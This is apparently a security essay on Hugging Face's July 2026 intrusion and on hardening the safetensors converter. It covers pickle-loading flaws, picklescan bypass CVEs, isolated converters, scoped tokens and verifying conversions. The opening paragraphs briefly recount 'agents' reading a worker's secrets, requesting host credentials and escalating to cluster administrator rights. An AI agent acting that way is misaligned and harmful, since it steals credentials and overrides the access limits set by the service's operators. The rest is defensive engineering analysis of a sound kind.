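The dataset workers were vulnerable in the same way as the safetensors converter in 2024, because they opened files from anyone with an account, kept secrets in their environment, and could send data out. HiddenLayer's researchers had stopped after receiving one message from the converter, but the agents used a worker's secrets and permissions to take control of several clusters.

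The first theft was in one way simpler than HiddenLayer's. HiddenLayer's researchers had to run code inside the converter to get near its token, whereas the agents read the worker's secrets as if they were rows in a table. Restricted loading, Hugging Face's later fix for the converter, would not have stopped this theft, because it prevents a file from calling functions and this file called none.

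Before the break-in, Hugging Face had repaired the converter, confined chat templates and improved how it stored credentials. BeyondMachines reported that after a separate theft of secrets from Spaces in 2024, the company introduced a key management service for those secrets and abolished tokens that belonged to whole organisations. Hugging Face later moved its internal secrets to a central system with automatic audits and finer control over access.

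These measures made the company's storage of secrets more secure, but the dataset workers still received a permanent database password in the same environment where they opened strangers' files. Securing the central store does little to protect a secret once a program has retrieved it and then reads a hostile file.

The agents then requested the host machine's credentials, which repeated the attack Wiz had published in 2024 even more closely. Hugging Face said at the time that it had resolved the issues Wiz found. It may have done so for the inference service, but the dataset workers could still make the same request in July 2026. The company blocked the request for all its containers only after the intrusion.

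Hugging Face also closed the two weaknesses in dataset handling. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and the signing key, and began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. It tightened the rules on which containers its clusters will start, which should prevent another container from taking over its host. The list of repairs published on 16 July does not include removing secrets from the workers' environment.

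Hugging Face also changed its alarms, and says a serious alert now reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. During the attack, its monitoring had connected the signs but had not marked the alert as urgent or called the staff on duty. A faster response could have made a large difference, because the intrusion took just under thirteen hours, on a Saturday, to go from one worker to administrator rights. It might not have protected the first secrets, which left the worker in the reply to a single request.

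## Repairs and designs that limit what one service can change

As far as its published code shows, the safetensors converter now relies on restricted loading alone to protect the bot's token. A more thorough repair would change the service so that hostile code could do little damage even if it ran.

### Restricted loading

Restricted loading is torch.load's weights_only option. Without it, the loader imports any function named in a pickle. With it, PyTorch checks each name against a list of permitted names and stops with an error if one is not on the list. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the restricted loader never imports anything while reading the file.

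The list of allowed types can be short because storing weights requires only a few. The PyTorch code change *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* allows plain values such as numbers and text, the usual containers for them, and PyTorch's own types for tensors and their stored data.

HiddenLayer's test file would have failed because its hidden code ran through eval, a Python function that runs text as code, and eval is not on the list. The loader would have stopped when it read the name eval, before calling the function, so the file could not have switched off the size check or sent a message from the live service.

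Hugging Face might have been able to turn on restricted loading without editing the script. The PyTorch change that introduced restricted loading also added an environment variable that turns it on throughout a program, and a Space's owner can set environment variables on its settings page. But restricted loading was off by default until PyTorch 2.6.

Some older files hold a whole model object instead of the weights alone, and the restricted loader refuses them. PyTorch recommends turning the restriction off for these files, though its error message limits this advice to files from a trusted source. A public converter takes files from untrusted sources, so it has to refuse them. The message also suggests adding the rejected function to the list of allowed functions. An operator who did this after every complaint would gradually recreate the original problem, because every later file could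 call the added functions too.

### Flaws in the restricted loader

A flaw in restricted loading became public in April 2025. A researcher, Ji'an Zhou, had found a way to run code from a model file even with the option switched on. In the report, which Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces, Zhou points out that PyTorch's documentation described this way of loading as safe and that people used it for that reason. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

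Even if Hugging Face had adopted restricted loading in 2023, as the auditors advised, anyone who discovered Zhou's method before Zhou did could have attacked the converter until the company upgraded PyTorch. No one is known to have used the method against the converter.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw, published in January 2026. In versions before 2.10.0, a specially made file could corrupt the program's memory during restricted loading and so potentially run code.

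PyTorch's documentation now warns that such corruption may still be possible. It can happen even after loading, when a program uses a tensor whose contents point outside the memory set aside for it. The documentation also says that restricted loading does not protect against denial of service, in which a file crashes the program or uses up the machine's resources. One such file could hold up everyone else in the converter's queue.

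### Scanning files first

HiddenLayer advised scanning a model before interacting with it in any way, because formats that can run code are tricky to handle. Unlike a repair to the converter, a scan can warn people who download the original file. A scanner can also pass an unusual but harmless model that the restricted loader would reject.

Picklescan, the free scanner that Hugging Face runs on uploads, relies on a blocklist of dangerous functions, so it can miss any that nobody has listed. It must also read each file exactly as PyTorch does, or an attacker can write a file that the two programs interpret differently. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three ways to bypass Picklescan.

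CVE-2025-10155, a flaw in picklescan, let attackers hide malicious code by giving an ordinary pickle a name ending in .bin. Picklescan tried to read the file as PyTorch's own kind of archive, failed, and missed the code. PyTorch identifies the format from the file's contents rather than its name, so it loaded the file normally. The safetensors converter accepts only files named pytorch_model.bin, so an attacker targeting it would have used that ending anyway.

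CVE-2025-10156 involved checksums, short numbers stored in an archive that let a program detect damage. A wrong checksum made picklescan stop scanning, but PyTorch still loaded the file.

The third flaw, CVE-2025-10157, was in the blocklist. Picklescan looked for the exact names of dangerous modules, so a file could import from a submodule of one and be labeled "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". JFrog overstates the flaw by calling it a complete bypass, because a service that refused suspicious files would still have been safe.

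JFrog reported the flaws in June 2025, and picklescan's maintainers fixed them on 2 September in version 0.0.31. JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) disclosed the file-name flaw later that month, and the full account followed in December. Another gap appeared in June 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-3490* (2026), versions of picklescan before 1.0.4 did not block one function that a file could use to reach all the blocked ones. OSV rates this flaw 10, the maximum severity.

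The alternative is an allowlist, which permits only approved functions, as restricted loading does. JFrog, which sells its own scanning service, prefers a well-maintained blocklist. It argues that strict allowlists slow developers down and encourage them to switch off the protection. This may be true in a company whose developers need to load unusual models by a deadline. The argument is weak when applied to a converter, which needs only the tensors and loses one conversion when it refuses a file.

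JFrog also recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. This would have defeated the file-name and checksum tricks, since both worked by making the scan fail. The service must also act on the scan result, which Hugging Face's inference service did not do in 2024.

### Separating the converter from the token

PyTorch's security policy, copied in Debian's *SECURITY.md*, advises running untrusted models in an isolated environment such as a container. A container did not protect the converter in 2024, because the bot's token was in there with the model.

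Privilege separation means splitting a program so that the part that reads untrusted files has no credentials. Hugging Face has not described a conversion service built this way, but one would need only standard components.

When someone requested a conversion, the service would record the repository's name and the model's exact version. A small program would download the pickle without opening it, which requires no token if the model is public. The service would then put the pickle in a fresh container with no network connection or credentials. The converter there would open the pickle, write a safetensors file and stop, and the service would delete the container. A separate program, the publisher, would hold the bot's token, check the new file and open one pull request.

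Using a fresh container for each conversion stops hostile code from remaining until the next user's model is converted. It would not protect a token kept inside the container, even without a network connection, because the hostile code could hide a copy of the token in the converted file. The token therefore has to be kept outside the container.

The publisher must also take the repository's name from the original request. If it accepted a name from the converter, hostile code there could name a well-known company's model as the destination and have the publisher propose altered weights to it as SFconvertbot. For the same reason, the publisher should supply the title, message and file name itself.

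Next, the publisher has to reject anything that is not a proper safetensors file. In their survey, Casey and colleagues counted a file as safetensors if its first eight bytes gave the length of a well-formed JSON header. That test is good enough for that purpose, but a file could pass it with other material hidden after the tensors.

The official safetensors library is stricter and refuses files with extra data at the end, a check that Hugging Face added in response to the 2023 audit. It also rejects headers with duplicate names, which other programs may accept and interpret differently. Dahlgren and colleagues described a trick that neither check stops. A safetensors file begins with the header length, and an attacker can sometimes choose a length whose bytes match the opening marker of another format. The publisher could remove such tricks by copying the tensors into a new file with its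 own header.

The publisher would still hold a powerful token while reading a file that hostile code may have written. This is much less dangerous than reading a pickle. Dahlgren and colleagues rated the library's memory safety as strong, and none of the malformed files they described could run code in it.

A perfectly valid file can still contain the wrong numbers, however, and no check of the format will reveal that.

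### Weaker tokens

The token could also be more limited. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises users to create a separate token for each application or purpose. A conversion service could go further and use a new token for each job, valid for a few minutes and for one repository. A thief would then have to act during the job and could reach only the model being converted. Larger systems also benefit from separate, limited credentials. In July 2026, one shared connector credential gave the agents access to most of Hugging Face's clusters.

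Some program still has to issue the short-lived tokens. After the July intrusion, Tailscale described a vault that stores the permanent credential, never releases it, and uses it to create temporary ones. The company conceded that such vaults take a lot of work to set up and maintain.

Tailscale also describes a proxy that sits between a program and the service it uses. The program sends its request without a credential, and the proxy adds one before passing the request on. Tailscale sells such a proxy and says it would have prevented the agents from reading the 136 keys if it had been fully deployed.

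In the converter, a proxy would have stopped hostile code from copying the bot's token but not from using it. The code could have sent the proxy a request to open a pull request on any model, and the proxy would have added the token. To prevent this, the proxy would have to check each request's target repository and contents, which is the publisher's job.

### Acting with the user's permission

A service can also act with the permission of whoever requests the conversion, so it does not need a powerful account. The safetensors converter once did this with tokens that users pasted in. Newer Spaces use OAuth, a standard sign-in method in which the user approves a list of permissions on the hub's own page. The hub then gives the application a token with only those permissions.

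One such Space converts models to GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers. Code published by Hugging Face shows that the conversion function originally took a token from the user. In *Use OAuth ("Sign in with Hugging Face")*, Wauplin proposed replacing this with OAuth, and the Space adopted the change on 30 April 2024.

As of September 2025, the settings in Hugging Face's *GGUF My Repo* requested the broad permissions read-repos, write-repos and manage-repos. According to the documentation of Auth.js, a library for adding logins to websites, these let an application read, change, create and delete the user's repositories. The Space has to create a repository for the converted model, but it has no obvious need to change the user's other models. If hostile code ran there and captured a user's token, it could replace or delete all of those models.

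Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also lists a narrower permission, contribute-repos, that lets an application create repositories and use only the ones it created. This seems enough for the GGUF Space, unless users want it to update repositories they made some other way.

Hugging Face has narrowed the permissions of at least one similar service. In *update oauth scope*, echarlaix removed the write-repos and manage-repos permissions from a Space that exports models to the ONNX format. The Space kept read-repos and write-discussions. According to Hugging Face's *Adding a Sign-In with HF button to your Space*, write-discussions lets an application open pull requests and post comments as the user. An attacker with a token from this Space could still read the user's private models and write in the user's name, but could not overwrite a model directly.

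None of these permissions limits an application to one existing repository of the user's choice. A user who wants that limit has to create a fine-grained token by hand and paste it into the form.

### The same hostile file in four designs

Suppose an attacker publishes a model under their own account. Its pickle file contains code that searches for tokens, sends out any it finds, and replaces the function that saves converted files. The attacker requests a conversion, hoping eventually to alter a well-known company's model.

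In the 2024 layout, the code reads SFconvertbot's token and sends it to the attacker, who can then propose an altered model to the company under the bot's name. The replacement function probably also stays in place and alters other people's conversions until someone restarts the service.

If the service uses restricted loading but keeps the token where it was, the loader stops at the first forbidden function and the attacker gets only an error message. But if the file exploits a flaw like the one Zhou found and the service has not upgraded PyTorch, the attacker gains everything available in the 2024 layout.

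In an isolated converter with a separate publisher, malicious code may run, but it has no access to a token or the network. It can replace the saving function, but the service deletes the container after the job. It can also write altered weights to the output file, which the publisher then proposes to the attacker's own repository, but the attacker could have uploaded those weights directly. The attacker gains only a pull request from the official bot, which might lead someone to wrongly assume that the new file matches the pickle.

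Finally, suppose the service works as it did in 2024 but uses a token from each user that is valid for one repository. The attacker's code first finds the attacker's own token, which gives them no new access. If the code keeps running in the process, it can collect later users' tokens and alter the models they submit. The company's model is at risk only if someone with rights over it uses the service during that time. Running each job in a fresh container would remove this risk too.

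| Design | What the code can read | Whose models it can alter | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 layout | The bot's token, and probably later users' models and tokens | It can propose changes to any public model and probably alter later conversions | Forged pull requests from the official bot, even after a restart |
| Restricted loading, same token | Nothing, unless the loader has a flaw | Nobody's, unless the loader has a flaw | A new flaw in PyTorch would restore the 2024 situation; a file could also crash the service |
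| Isolated converter, separate publisher | The attacker's own model | The attacker's own | Wrong weights in a valid file; a flaw in the container or the publisher |
| User's token for one repository | The attacker's own token, and later users' tokens if the code persists | The attacker's own, and those of later users if the code persists | Theft of later users' models and tokens, one repository at a time |

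A service can combine these protections by using restricted loading inside an isolated converter. An attacker would then need one flaw in PyTorch to run code and another in the container or the publisher to reach anything valuable. Wiz showed in 2024 that such flaws do occur when it found one in Hugging Face's shared store of container images.

### Repeating a conversion to check it

An owner who doubts a converted file can repeat the conversion and compare the results. The owner needs the proposed safetensors file and the pickle from the repository version that the bot converted, since a later pickle may differ for innocent reasons. They convert the pickle in a container with no tokens or network connection, using restricted loading and an up-to-date PyTorch.

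The comparison should run in a new process that opens only the two safetensors files, so that code hidden in the pickle cannot tamper with it.

If the two files have the same hash, they are identical. Different hashes don't prove tampering, because another version of the software may arrange the tensors differently or write a different header. When the hashes differ, the owner needs a program that matches the tensors by name and compares their shapes, number types and values.

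Shared weights make this harder. Many language models use the same weights in the layer that turns words into numbers and the layer that turns numbers back into words. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, one tensor contains the numbers 1 to 9 and another contains only the even ones. PyTorch saves the nine numbers once and records that both tensors use them. If someone loads the file and doubles the even numbers in the shorter tensor, they also change in the longer one.

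When a pickle holds the same weights under two names, the converter keeps only one of the names, so a name missing from the converted file may be harmless. Repeating the conversion with the same script should leave out the same name. An owner who uses a different tool should check that both names in the pickle hold the same numbers, because otherwise a forger could remove a layer and pass it off as a duplicate.

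Sharing also makes file size a poor guide to whether a conversion is faithful. In another of PyTorch's examples, a program saves five numbers taken from a tensor of 999, and the file contains all 999. A faithful conversion could be much smaller.

Some conversions also change the number type, for example by storing each weight in two bytes instead of four. In F16, a two-byte type, a weight of 0.0213 becomes about 0.0213013. The owner should round the original weights in the same way and require them to match the converted weights exactly, because accepting small differences could let a backdoor through. The safetensors converter is supposed to leave every number unchanged, so a pull request from it that changes the type would be suspicious. GGUF conversions often reduce precision much further, and reproducing one exactly may require the same software version and settings.

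Dahlgren and colleagues noted that safetensors files can contain the special value "not a number", which by convention does not equal itself. A comparison program that checks values would therefore report a difference between two identical tensors that contain it, so it is better to compare the raw bytes.

A match shows that the new file is a faithful copy, but the original model could still have a backdoor. An owner who makes this comparison already has their own safetensors file and might as well publish that one. The method is probably more useful to companies that depend on someone else's model, or to anyone investigating files that owners merged before the converter was repaired.

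The service could also run each conversion twice in separate containers and publish the file only if the results agreed. This would catch a fault or tampering in one container, but not a hostile pickle that produced the same wrong weights both times.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a program uses a secret key to compute a short value from the file's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. If an attacker steals a write token and replaces a signed model, the new file will fail the check unless the attacker also has the secret key.

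A signature does not show that the weights were correct when the service signed them. If the converter holds the key, hostile code can alter a model and then sign it. Keeping the key in the publisher protects the key, but the publisher will still sign a valid file that contains the wrong weights, because it has no correct weights to compare them with. The signature would make the bad file look more trustworthy.

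In the attack on LiteLLM, the attackers appear to have uploaded the malicious versions without using the project's build system. Users' software would have rejected those versions if it had accepted only releases signed by that system. But a signing key stored in the build environment would have been as easy to steal as the publishing credentials.

A conversion service could more usefully sign a record of each job that lists the hashes of the pickle and the new file, along with the converter's version. Anyone could then repeat the conversion with the same software. If the weights came out differently, the signed record would show that the service had published the wrong ones.

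### What the protections cost

The 2024 service loaded Python and PyTorch once and used them for every job. A service that starts a fresh container for each job has to load them every time, move the model between programs, and read the result again to check it. The extra work is modest for GPT-2 Large, which takes up about three gigabytes, but some language models are more than a hundred times larger, and converting those twice would take a lot of computing. The delay would also affect people whose copy of the transformers library requests a conversion automatically.

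A separate publisher is also one more program to write and maintain. Tailscale says companies neglect such measures because "when security requires work, people don't do it".

Restricted loading would also leave some models unconverted because it blocks files that contain a whole model object. People who want those models must load the pickle files themselves or do without. An isolated converter could load such files without restrictions, since it holds little worth stealing, but it would often need the model's own code to rebuild the object.

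Requiring the owner's permission would probably prevent the most conversions, since most owners ignored the bot's pull requests. Most of their models would probably still exist only as pickles, and users would have kept loading them. The service could let anyone propose a conversion in their own name, as it did at first, but owners would again receive weights from strangers. An isolated converter with a separate publisher avoids both problems, which is a good reason to prefer it despite the extra work.
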